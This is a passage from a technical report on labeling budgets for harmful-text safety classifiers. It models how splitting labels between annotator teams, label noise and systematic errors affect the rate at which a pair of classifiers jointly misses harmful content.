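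Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains why similarity rises with capability. Difficulty can still explain much of the correlation between any two given models, so this finding doesn't contradict Alotaibi and Ahmed or the Eckhardt-Lee model.

Some researchers conclude from shared mistakes that combining models is pointless, but that depends on the rule for combining them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time when they are wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which is worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. For harmful texts under the either-flags rule, the last figure is the relevant one. (Fifteen classifiers would of course also raise far too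 many false alarms.)

Shared mistakes are a bigger concern when language models write the labels. If a different model labels each training set, the two sets may still contain many of the same systematic errors, and the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that using more capable models could make the remaining errors more alike. Using a model to label the test set is also risky. If it mislabels some harmful texts as harmless and both classifiers make the same mistake, the test won't count those misses, and the developer will underestimate how much harmful text the pair lets through.

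### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

Human annotators disagree about harmful language. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated online comments as more toxic than a control group did. It also mentions a study of 20,000 tweets in which agreement between annotators was low (a kappa of 0.25).

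These differences carry over to classifiers. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes an experiment that sorted annotators into groups with similar judgments and trained classifiers on the labels of groups that disagreed with each other. The classifiers did poorly on test sets labeled by other groups. But each test set reflected its own group's idea of what is toxic, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers would miss different texts under one common definition.

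*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) mentions other classifiers whose annotators differed in gender, first language, age or education. Researchers compared their precision (the share of flagged texts that are really toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). Neither number measures how much the classifiers' misses overlap. Two classifiers with 90% recall each miss a tenth of the toxic texts, and it could be the same tenth or a completely different one.

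Disagreement between annotators is also less useful if one group is just stricter. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labeled posts and highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two annotators chose different labels for a post near the border between hateful and offensive, they highlighted largely the same words 73% of the time. They apparently noticed the same things but differed on how bad a post must be to count as hateful. A classifier trained on a stricter team's labels will catch more harm and raise more false alarms, but a developer can get much the same effect by lowering the other classifier's threshold. A second team adds more when it recognizes harms that the first team doesn't understand, like the threats in dialect.

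None of these studies isolates the effect of separate labeling on which harmful texts two classifiers miss, and possibly no published study does. The closest experiment, with Gottschalk and colleagues' image classifiers, used a single source of labels. A direct test would need two sets of texts. Team A labels both sets, and team B labels the second set again under the same guidelines. The developer trains a classifier on each of the three resulting training sets, then uses a common test set to measure ρ between the classifier trained on the first set and each of the other two. If the classifiers are about equally accurate, the difference between the two values of ρ is the effect of using a second team. A third team could label the second set under different guidelines to show how much more the guidelines add.

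## Should both classifiers be trained on all the labels instead?

A developer who has paid for 20,000 labels can train two classifiers on all of them without buying more. This shared-label pair is harder for the split pair to beat than a single classifier is, because it also has a backup and both of its classifiers train on the full set. Splitting the labels makes sense only if it lowers the correlation between the two classifiers' misses enough to make up for the accuracy lost by training each on fewer labels.

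### How much the correlation has to fall

Call the miss correlations of the two pairs ρ_split and ρ_shared. Each member of the shared-label pair has the miss rate of a classifier trained on all the labels, p₁, and each member of the split pair has the higher miss rate p₂. The split pair lets less harm through if

p₂² + ρ_split·p₂(1 − p₂) < p₁² + ρ_shared·p₁(1 − p₁).

In the running example, p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 6.2%. Solving for ρ_shared gives

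ρ_shared > 0.03 + 1.22·ρ_split.

| Correlation in the split pair | Harmful texts the split pair lets through | It wins if the shared-label pair's correlation is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.51 |
| 0.58 | 3.7% | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 1.00 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.58 for image classifiers with separate data. At that correlation, the split pair does better than the shared-label pair only if the shared-label pair's correlation is above about 0.73. The bottom row matches the earlier break-even point of 0.80, because a shared-label pair with a correlation of 1 catches exactly what a single classifier catches.

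If miss rates are low, separate labels are better roughly when ρ_split < 2^(−b)·ρ_shared, where b is the learning exponent. They have to reduce the correlation by about 19% if b is 0.3, and by about 7% if b is 0.1.

Fixing the total false-alarm rate affects this comparison less than the comparison with the single classifier, because both pairs need stricter thresholds. If each pair blocks 1% of harmless texts and its two classifiers never flag the same harmless text, the split pair at ρ_split = 0.58 still performs as well as the shared-label pair at ρ_shared = 0.73. Each lets through 6.1% of harmful texts, while the single classifier lets through only 5%. To do better than the single classifier, the shared-label pair needs a correlation below 0.58 and the split pair needs one below 0.46.

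Classifiers trained on the same labels may also share more false alarms, which would let them use lower thresholds. If half of each classifier's false alarms overlap in the shared-label pair and none do in the split pair, the split pair does better at 0.58 only if ρ_shared exceeds 0.90.

### The image experiment from 2021

Gottschalk and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on the same images with pairs trained on disjoint halves, though their experiment is old and used very small networks. They ran each comparison ten times, both on handwritten letters (EMNIST, 60,000 training images) and on CIFAR10.

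| Task and training data | Error rate of each network | Correlation of errors | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same images | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| EMNIST, disjoint halves | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| CIFAR10, same images | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| CIFAR10, disjoint halves | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% |

The last column comes from putting the published accuracies and correlations into the formula for J, and isn't in the paper itself. The table's pairs with disjoint halves also differ in architecture and initialization. Averaging over all pairs with disjoint halves gives 6.4% for EMNIST. Gottschalk and colleagues report a joint accuracy of about 93.5% for an ordinary pair on EMNIST, which matches the 6.5%. But they define joint accuracy in two different ways, so this is only a rough check.

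On EMNIST, splitting the data lowered the correlation enough to almost exactly cancel the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR10, splitting was clearly worse. The networks lost six percentage points of accuracy, and the correlation in the pair with shared images would have had to exceed 0.91 for the split pair to do better.

This comparison also depends on how much data the networks with shared images had, which is unclear. If they had all of it, the table directly compares a shared-label pair with a split pair. If they had only half, a pair trained on all the labels would probably do better than the table shows. Either way, the experiment doesn't support splitting labels that all come from one source.

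### Making classifiers differ without splitting the labels

Two classifiers trained on the same labels need to differ in some other way, and changing the architecture isn't always enough. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave one network an extra layer, the correlation on EMNIST stayed at 0.71. Changing how they chose the initial weights had no effect either.

Yet on EMNIST, even networks with the same data, architecture and initialization method had a correlation of 0.71. Only randomness in training, such as different random starting weights, can explain why this was 0.29 below 1. Separate data lowered the correlation by another 0.13. On CIFAR10, randomness lowered it by 0.27 and separate data by another 0.08. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly finds that randomness in training contributes more to a network's uncertainty than the choice of data sample does, although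 it measures uncertainty in predictions and not shared misses.

For this reason, researchers who combine neural networks have usually trained every network on all the data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) considers bagging, an older method that trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which can make the networks worse. Training every network on the whole dataset, with random starting weights and a random order of examples, worked well enough. In tests on four classification datasets, Hauptvogel and Igel's *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that bagging reduced performance.

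These results are less decisive for safety classifiers. The networks' predictions were averaged or put to a vote, so a correct detection by only one network counted for less than it would under the either-flags rule. Guard models also usually start from a pretrained language model. Two that start from the same model have nearly identical initial weights, so randomness in fine-tuning may make them differ less than networks trained from scratch.

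A developer can also train classifiers to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that discourages one network from choosing the same wrong answer as the other. On EMNIST, a moderate penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, but slightly reduced individual accuracy. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but individual accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. For a safety classifier, it would make sense to apply the penalty only to harmful texts, so that it doesn't also reduce the overlap in false alarms.

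Showing the classifiers different views of the same input had a larger effect. In another of their experiments, five networks each saw a handwritten digit from a different angle. Each network was right 70% to 82% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, and for 97% of the digits, at least one network was right. When five networks all saw the same images of letters, each was right about 91% of the time, but at least one was right for 96% of the letters. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The networks with different views didn't need separate labels, since a digit has the same label from every angle.

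The different views can even come from inside one model. *LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026) fits simple classifiers to several layers of one image model, all using the same 16 labeled images per class. Combining them raised average accuracy over 11 datasets to 79.5%, from 78.0% with the final layer alone. A more elaborate classifier on a single layer didn't produce the same gain, which suggests that the layers contain somewhat different information. The gain is small, though, and choosing which layers to combine requires additional labeled images.

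With shared labels, trying more candidates takes more computing time but no more training labels. A developer can train five different classifiers on all 20,000 labels and keep the pair with the lowest joint miss rate. Hauptvogel and Igel use the same quantity, under the name "tandem loss", to decide how much weight each network should get. Choosing a pair this way requires labeled examples that none of the classifiers trained on. The developer should then measure the chosen pair on a separate labeled set, because the low score of the best of ten possible pairs will be partly due to luck.

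### A probe and a classifier with the same training data

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), part of Anthropic's work on safeguards for its Claude models, tested this approach on classifiers that detect conversations giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It compared two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, with a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations. The larger external classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size. All three drew on the same training data, but the probe needed only about a quarter of it.

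The test set contained about 7,000 conversations in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier and combination to block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the comparison holds the total false-alarm rate fixed.

The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, almost as low as the larger external classifier's and lower than the smaller one's. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's gave the lowest rate, substantially below that of either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was also lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers' scores.

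This is good evidence that a shared-label pair can beat a single classifier at the same false-alarm rate, provided the two classifiers look at different things. It doesn't show that a shared-label pair beats a split pair, because none of the classifiers were trained on separate labels.

A developer can't compare the rank correlation with ρ, because the rank correlation describes scores rather than misses. If some of the attempts produced harmless answers, mixing them with the harmful ones would also have raised the rank correlation.

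Several details of the experiment could have affected the result:

- Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test set itself, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. Equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the larger classifier, so the effect is probably small for that pair.
- The probe learned from scores that another classifier had assigned to the conversations, instead of the original labels. Training on the original labels gave similar performance, but the experiment doesn't isolate how this choice affects the correlation.
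- A success rate of 1.4% corresponds to only about 100 conversations if the denominator is all 7,000.

In the final system, the probe screened all conversations and sent about 5.5% of them to the external classifier, and the two then decided jointly. People paid to test the system found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. An earlier system without the probe had five in 569,000. That rate would produce one or two in 198,000 attempts, so these counts can't establish that the probe lowered the rate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the probe and the external classifier each detect things the other misses. But the external classifier can't catch anything that the probe fails to send on.

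That the probe needed only a quarter of the data also suggests splitting the labels unevenly. Suppose a probe in the running example reaches a 5% miss rate with 5,000 labels. The developer could have a second team label those 5,000 and train the external classifier on the other 15,000, which would raise the external classifier's miss rate only from 5% to about 5.5%. If the shared-label version has a correlation of 0.73, this uneven split is better than sharing at any correlation below about 0.70, whereas an even split between two ordinary classifiers is better only below 0.58. Separate labels are therefore most attractive when one of the classifiers needs few of them.

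### Mistakes that both classifiers inherit

However different the members of a shared-label pair are, they learn from the same mistakes in the labels. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) gives a simple model of this for networks that predict numbers. Each network's error has one part that comes from the training data, which all the networks share, and one that comes from randomness in its own training. If these parts have variances D and T, the average of M networks has an error with variance

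D + T/M.

Adding networks reduces only the second term, and splitting the data doesn't necessarily reduce the first. In many simple models, halving the data doubles D and averaging two networks trained on independent data halves it, so D ends up the same as for one network trained on all the data.

Unlike a shared-label pair, a split pair can avoid systematic label errors, such as marking threats in a dialect as harmless, if its second team doesn't make them.

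In the next table, systematic errors make every classifier trained on one team's labels miss a certain share of harmful texts. The single classifier still misses 5% in total, including these systematic misses. On all other texts, both pairs have a miss correlation of 0.5. The table ignores false alarms.

| Harmful texts missed because of systematic errors | Shared-label pair | Split pair, teams with different errors | Split pair, teams with the same errors |
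|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The split pair does as well as the other pair when systematic errors cause the single classifier to miss about 0.6% of harmful texts, or roughly an eighth of everything it misses. If the second team makes half of the same errors, that threshold rises to about 1.1%. If it makes all of them, splitting the labels is never worthwhile. These comparisons assume that the correlation on other texts is equally high for both pairs, which puts the split pair at somewhat of a disadvantage because training on separate items may be enough to lower its correlation.

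So a developer should prefer separate labels when systematic errors probably cause more than an eighth of the misses and a second team or set of guidelines would avoid most of those errors. Both conditions might hold when a single team labels unfamiliar dialects or technical subjects. If the same annotators would label both halves under the same rules, the developer should train both classifiers on all the labels.

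The developer can't tell which case applies by testing on data labeled by the same team that labeled the training data. If that team labeled a threat in dialect as safe, the test will count a false alarm when the split pair correctly blocks it. At least some of the test labels need to come from people who don't share the first team's blind spots.

A developer could also pay two teams and train both classifiers on all the labels. If the teams disagree about whether a kind of threat is harmful, both classifiers will be trained on conflicting examples and tend to score such texts near 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would block them, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would let them through. In a split pair, the classifier trained only on labels from the team that marked these threats as harmful could score them high enough to be blocked at either threshold. Pooling keeps all the training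 data for both classifiers, so it is worth testing before splitting the labels, especially if the filter can use a low threshold without too many false alarms.

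## How do annotator prices and label noise change the split?

A second team costs money before it labels anything, its labels may cost more or less than the first team's, and both teams make mistakes. The comparisons so far have left this out by treating every label as equally expensive and equally good. Random mistakes have little effect on the choice between a single classifier and a split pair, but systematic mistakes can decide it.

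### The fixed cost of a second team

A second team adds a fixed cost for guidelines, training and someone to check its work, however many labels it produces. The first team's fixed costs are the same under both options, so they don't affect the comparison. If the second team's fixed cost takes a share F of the budget, each half-budget classifier in the running example has a miss rate of 5% × (2/(1 − F))^0.3.

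| Fixed cost, share of budget | Labels per classifier | Miss rate of each | ρ*, ignoring false alarms | ρ*, total false alarms held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 6.2% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 6.4% | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 6.6% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 7.2% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The last column assumes the two classifiers share no false alarms. Even a fixed cost of 40% lowers ρ* less than the false-alarm limit does, because the learning curve is so flat.

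The share depends mostly on the price of a label. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a campaign to classify camera images in which 23,894 labels took about 55 hours, or eight seconds each. Deciding whether a conversation is harmful takes longer, since just reading 500 words takes about two minutes at normal speed. The next table converts these times into rough prices, assuming wages of $15 an hour for a crowd worker and $100 for an expert, and $1 per million tokens for a language model that reads 2,000 tokens per item, including the guidelines.

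| Labeler and task | Price per label | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, simple image | 3.5 cents | $690 |
| Crowd worker, 500-word conversation | 50 cents | $10,000 |
| Expert, 500-word conversation | $3.33 | $67,000 |
| Language model, 500-word conversation | 0.2 cents | $40 |

If setting up a second team costs $4,000, setup would take 40% of the budget for labeling conversations with crowd workers but only 6% with experts. A second team of experts is therefore easier to justify than a second crowd, at least on fixed costs. For simple images, setup would cost more than all the labels.

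### Dividing the money

Suppose classifier A's labels cost c_A each and classifier B's cost c_B, and the developer spends m_A and m_B on them. If each miss rate follows p = a·n^(−b), then

p_A = a_A·(m_A/c_A)^(−b_A),

and likewise for B. When miss rates are small, the formula for J with unequal miss rates simplifies to

J ≈ p_A·p_B + ρ√(p_A·p_B).

For a given ρ, this depends only on the product of the two miss rates. An extra dollar spent on A lowers the logarithm of that product by b_A/m_A, and an extra dollar spent on B lowers it by b_B/m_B. At the best division these are equal, so

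m_A/m_B = b_A/b_B.

The annotators' prices don't affect how the money should be split. If both learning exponents are 0.3, each classifier should get half of the money, even if one team charges four times as much per label as the other. The cheaper team then produces four times as many labels. If the exponents are 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier with the 0.3 exponent should get three quarters of the money.

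Getting the split slightly wrong has little effect on the joint miss rate. With equal exponents of 0.3, the rate is 3% to 5% higher in relative terms with a 70/30 split than with an even split.

Prices still affect whether to divide the money, because the pair has to miss less often than a single classifier trained on the cheaper labels. Suppose the budget is $20,000, the first team charges $1 per label, and a second team produces equally good labels for 50 cents. Spending everything on the second team buys 40,000 labels, enough to train a classifier with a miss rate of 4.1%. Dividing the money gives two classifiers with miss rates of 6.2% and 5.0%, and the pair ties with the single classifier when the correlation between their misses is 0.72. This break-even correlation, ρ*, falls to 0.56 if the second team charges 10 cents. These values ignore false alarms and fixed costs.

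The rule for dividing money fails when the miss rates are very unequal, because it treats ρ as a constant. Two classifiers can't both miss more texts than the better one misses alone, so if A is the better one,

ρ ≤ √(p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A))).

With miss rates of 5% for A and 50% for B, ρ can't exceed 0.23. At that limit, B catches nothing that A misses, and any money spent on B is wasted unless it makes B good enough to catch some of A's misses. Even then, the rule would give B half the budget if the exponents were equal.

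An error floor also changes the division. If a classifier's miss rate is p and its floor is c, more labels reduce only p − c, and the effective exponent is b(p − c)/p. A classifier with an exponent of 0.3 and a 5% miss rate, of which 3 points are floor, has an effective exponent of 0.12. If the other classifier has an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, it should get about 70% of the money.

### A language model as the second labeler

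If a language model can label 20,000 conversations for $40, adding a second classifier uses almost none of the first one's labeling budget. The developer can keep the single classifier and add one trained on the model's labels. If false alarms aren't limited, the second classifier helps whenever it catches something the first misses. If total false alarms are fixed at 1% and the two classifiers have none in common, an equally accurate second classifier helps only if ρ is below 0.58, the same limit as for the shared-label pair.

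Developers already use models for much of this work. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on synthetic data. But the studies of language models' shared errors suggest that a cheap model may repeat the first source's mistakes if that source is also a model.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to answer questions such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items, and a screening pass that didn't see the intended answers removed every example where its answer differed from the intended one. Khan and Misri point out that this screening can't remove a mistake that the generator and the screener share.

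They then had a model from another family label the test items. It disagreed with the existing labels on only 3.5% of them, but the disagreements weren't spread evenly. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it picked the option that the trained models were most likely to confuse with the labeled answer. The trained model also erred on 40% of the disputed items, compared with 12% of the others. Either these items are hard for all the models, or some of the original labels are wrong. In both cases, a second model seems to have trouble with much the same items as the first.

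A classifier trained on the first team's labels is an even worse second source. In *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020) have people label some images, train a classifier on them and let it label the images it is most confident about. This cut the cost of labeling by up to a factor of six, although on the hardest of their three datasets the method had people label nearly everything. This is a sensible way to extend one team's labels, but if that team marks a type of fraud as harmless, the classifier will probably do so too, with high confidence.

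Cheap labels can also stop being useful as the budget grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at an assumed price of $1 with weak ones at 10 cents, averaging over five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. By the usual formula for random noise, the weak labels should be the better buy at any budget if their errors were purely random and no more than about a third of them were wrong. The switch to good labels suggests the weak ones contained mistakes that didn't average out.

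### What random mistakes cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the case in which each label is flipped independently with a probability η below one half. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of texts will disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + ε(1 − 2η),

because it disagrees with the correct labels on the texts it gets wrong and with the flipped labels on the rest. A perfect rule disagrees at a rate of η. Noise therefore shrinks the difference between a bad rule and a perfect one from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples, so n noisy labels are worth roughly

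n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* arrives at a similar squared dependence. Both results are guarantees about how many examples are enough, so the factor is a rule of thumb when applied to a particular classifier.

With 10% noise, a label is worth 0.64 clean ones. But if both options use equally noisy labels, this hardly affects the choice between them. Suppose the 5% miss rate in the running example comes from clean labels. With 10% noise, the single classifier's miss rate rises from 5% to 5.7%, and each half-budget classifier's rises from 6.2% to 7.0%. The ratio between the two rates stays the same, so ρ* remains 0.80.

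The choice changes more if one team is noisier. Suppose the first team, whose labels give the 5% miss rate, gets 5% of them wrong and the second gets 20% wrong. A label from the second team is then worth 0.44 labels from the first, as if it cost 2.25 times as much. The second classifier misses 7.9% of harmful texts, and ρ* falls to 0.70. Annotators within a team can also differ in accuracy. *REALM* (2026) points out that standard fine-tuning ignores who wrote each label, so the model learns the mistakes of the least expert annotators. A developer who records who labeled each text can give those annotators' labels less weight.

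Khan and Misri's experiment gives a rough check on the formula, since they measured both the learning curve and the effect of noise. They replaced some training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. The formula estimates how many labels the noise effectively removes, and on their learning curve, losing that many would lower accuracy by 0.9 points at 10% noise and 4.1 points at 20%. The measured losses were 0.2 points (95% interval from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 1.7) and 3.4 points. At 40% noise, the predicted loss of more than 12 points is much too high, since the measured loss was 8.7. One likely reason is that most of their questions have more than two options, so random mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. They did only one training run at each noise level.

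In every noisy run, the model's average confidence also fell below its accuracy. A safety classifier trained on noisy labels may similarly give harmful texts lower scores, so the developer should choose a new threshold.

Random label noise does more damage when harmful texts are rare. If 3.6% of 20,000 texts are harmful, flipping 10% of all labels leaves 648 harmful texts labeled harmful, along with 1,928 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. Real annotators probably mislabel ordinary texts such as recipes less often than that, but even a 1% error rate on both harmful and harmless texts would make about a fifth of the "harmful" labels wrong.

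### Labeling each item three times

A common response to noise is to have three people label each item and take the majority. If each person errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. At 10% noise this is 2.8%, so each item is worth 0.89 clean labels. But the developer pays for three labels per item, so each label is worth only 0.30 clean labels, less than half the 0.64 it would be worth if every item were labeled once.

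If new items are free, labeling each item three times and taking the majority vote is worse at every noise level than labeling three times as many items once. Three votes multiply the value of an item by (1 + 2η(1 − η))², which is at most 2.25, but the budget then covers only a third as many items. If items cost money to obtain, repeated labeling can be better. The last column of the next table shows the minimum item cost at which this happens, as a multiple of the price of a label.

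| Noise, η | Value per label, each item labeled once | Value per label, three votes | Three votes win if an item costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.32 | 9.0 labels |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.0 labels |

Ordinary chat messages cost a developer almost nothing, but a specialist may need an hour to write a successful attack on a chatbot. Each label takes only two minutes, so it makes sense to label such attacks three times.

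Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, were more favorable to repeated labeling. They added simulated noise to 12 datasets and trained decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple tests. They found that repeated labeling could be better even when labels weren't especially cheap, provided they were noisy, and that the advantage could be considerable once items had a cost. The formula gives the same result for costly items but not for free ones. The difference may be partly because a decision tree can grow a branch to fit a mislabeled example, so labeling mistakes reduce its accuracy more than the formula assumes.

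For language models, labeling each item once has worked better than labeling it several times. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) used 12,000 annotations either to label 12,000 items once or to collect three votes on each of 4,000 items. Across four language tasks and three models of different sizes, three votes scored lower in every case. On detecting offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. Using the best available labels for all 12,000 items raised the single-label score only to 82.0, so label noise had lowered it by just 0.5 points.

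Choosing which items to relabel is more efficient than relabeling everything. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 items once, then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 whose labels fitted a trained model worst. This scored 81.6 on offensive language, barely above labeling everything once. *ActiveLab* (2023) found a clearer benefit in simulations on robot-navigation data. Its selective relabeling did at least as well as single labels, even with a huge supply of new items, and its advantage grew as noise increased. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labeling many items once is better when items are cheap and workers are good enough.

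A developer who does want repeated labels can save money by varying the number per item. With 10% noise, buying a third label only when the first two disagree takes an average of 2.18 labels per item and gives the same accuracy as three votes. Each label is then worth 0.41 clean ones, compared with 0.30 when every item gets three votes and 0.64 when every item gets one label. In simulations in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024), taking account of each annotator's known accuracy made 2.75 labels per item as good as a majority vote of five. According to *Minority Reports* (2025), leaving out unnecessary repeats can cut annotation costs by 35% while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

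For test sets, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, labeling each item once is the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Exceptions include items that are expensive to obtain and cases where the exact error rate matters more than the ranking. The exact rate matters for J because if 1% of the test items labeled harmful are really harmless, even a perfect pair will seem to have a joint miss rate of 1%.

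### Mistakes that more labels don't remove

All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), for instance, treats annotation errors as typically rare, independent events and argues that relabeling always lowers the noise rate. But an annotator who can't read a dialect will make the same mistake when relabeling the same text.

The same number of wrong labels can have very different effects. If a team mislabels 3% of texts at random, the effect is equivalent to losing 12% of the labels, and the running example's miss rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. If the team instead labels as harmless every text of a kind that makes up 3% of all harmful texts, the miss rate can't fall below 3%.

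Sheng and colleagues' formula for majority votes implies that repeated labeling lowers quality whenever a single label is more likely to be wrong than right. If 60% of the labels for a kind of text are wrong, a majority of three annotators will be wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time.

Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones, even when they are a minority of the labels. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with each answer's most easily confused alternative, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements. On their learning curve, the first loss is similar to that from discarding about 80% of the training data, and the second to that from discarding about 60%. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because they used the test items to identify which answers models confuse.

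Suppose that 3 points of the single classifier's 5% miss rate are a floor that doesn't depend on the number of labels. Halving the labels then raises only the other 2 points, to 2.5, so each half-budget classifier misses 5.5%. The next table gives the pair's joint miss rate for different amounts of overlap between the two teams' systematic errors.

| Overlap of the two floors | Other misses independent | Other misses correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.5, total false alarms held at 1% |
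|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.1% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Half | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| None | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

If the teams share the whole floor, the pair misses at least 3%, and almost all of its misses in the first column come from the floor. With a realistic correlation between the other misses and a limit on false alarms, the pair does slightly worse than the single classifier. If the teams share none of the floor, the pair lets through less than half as much as the single classifier, even in the last column.

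The floor also flattens the learning curve, which raises ρ* from 0.80 to 0.91 if false alarms are ignored. But if the floors overlap completely, ρ rises too. It reaches 0.54 even if all other misses are independent, and 0.77 if those misses have a correlation of 0.5. Giving both teams the same guidelines can cause this overlap, much as the common specification did in the PODS experiment.

### Correcting labels or training a second classifier

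A second team can check the first team's labels instead of labeling its own training set. The next table compares the two uses with a 3-point floor, a total false-alarm rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two classifiers' other misses. Every option uses 20,000 labels, and the table leaves out the second team's fixed cost.

| Use of the second team | Miss rate if it doesn't share the floor | Miss rate if it does |
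|---|---|---|
| No second team: single classifier | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Train a second classifier on 10,000 labels | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Check all of the first team's 10,000 labels | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Check 2,000 of the first team's 18,000 labels and correct the pattern | 2.1% | 5.1% |

The last option is best if the teams have different blind spots. If the first team has been marking a type of fraud as harmless, relabeling the few affected items removes the error floor caused by those wrong labels, and the single classifier keeps nearly all of its training data. If the teams share the blind spot, this option also wastes the least money.

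It works only if the check reveals the pattern. Suppose half of the labeled texts are harmful and the second team checks a random 2,000. About 1,000 of these are harmful, including 30 of the kind that the first team mislabels. Thirty disagreements about the same type of fraud are easy to notice. If only 3.6% of the texts are harmful, the sample will contain about two such cases, which a reviewer could dismiss as ordinary slips. The developer should oversample texts that are likely to be harmful.

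Choosing the items whose labels fit the model worst, as Chen and colleagues did, probably won't find these errors. A classifier that has learned a systematic mistake predicts the same wrong labels, so those labels fit it well. A small classifier trained on the second team's labels is better for finding them, because it can identify texts where the two teams would disagree.

Correcting the labels also requires someone to decide which team is right. A split pair avoids this decision and catches the fraud, but it will also block questions about medication if the second team wrongly labels them as harmful. Correcting the labels can prevent both the missed fraud and the wrongly blocked questions, so it is more attractive when the false-alarm limit is tight.

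A developer could start by having the second team check a few thousand of the first team's labels. If the disagreements fall into a few types that a new guideline can describe, correcting the labels is probably the better use of money. If the first team's mistakes are spread over many small subjects, each with too few examples for a reviewer to notice a pattern, a second classifier trained on the second team's labels may still learn to avoid some of them.

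## How should one decide when the correlation is uncertain?

A developer choosing between the options usually doesn't know ρ, because the second team hasn't labeled anything yet. Measuring ρ takes labels that could have been used to train a classifier, and mistakes in the test labels can distort the result. Sometimes the developer doesn't need to know ρ, because every plausible value leads to the same choice.

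### What a measurement costs

In the running example with total false alarms held at 1% and no overlap between them, each half-budget classifier misses 9.8% of harmful texts, the single classifier misses 5%, and ρ* is 0.46. The simplest way to find out which side of ρ* the pair is on is to run it on harmful test texts and count how many get past both classifiers. The joint miss rate J is 5.0% if ρ is 0.46 and 6.3% if ρ is 0.60. The number of test texts needed to tell a rate J₁ from a rate J₀ is about

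n = [1.96√(J₀(1 − J₀)) + 0.84√(J₁(1 − J₁))]² / (J₁ − J₀)².

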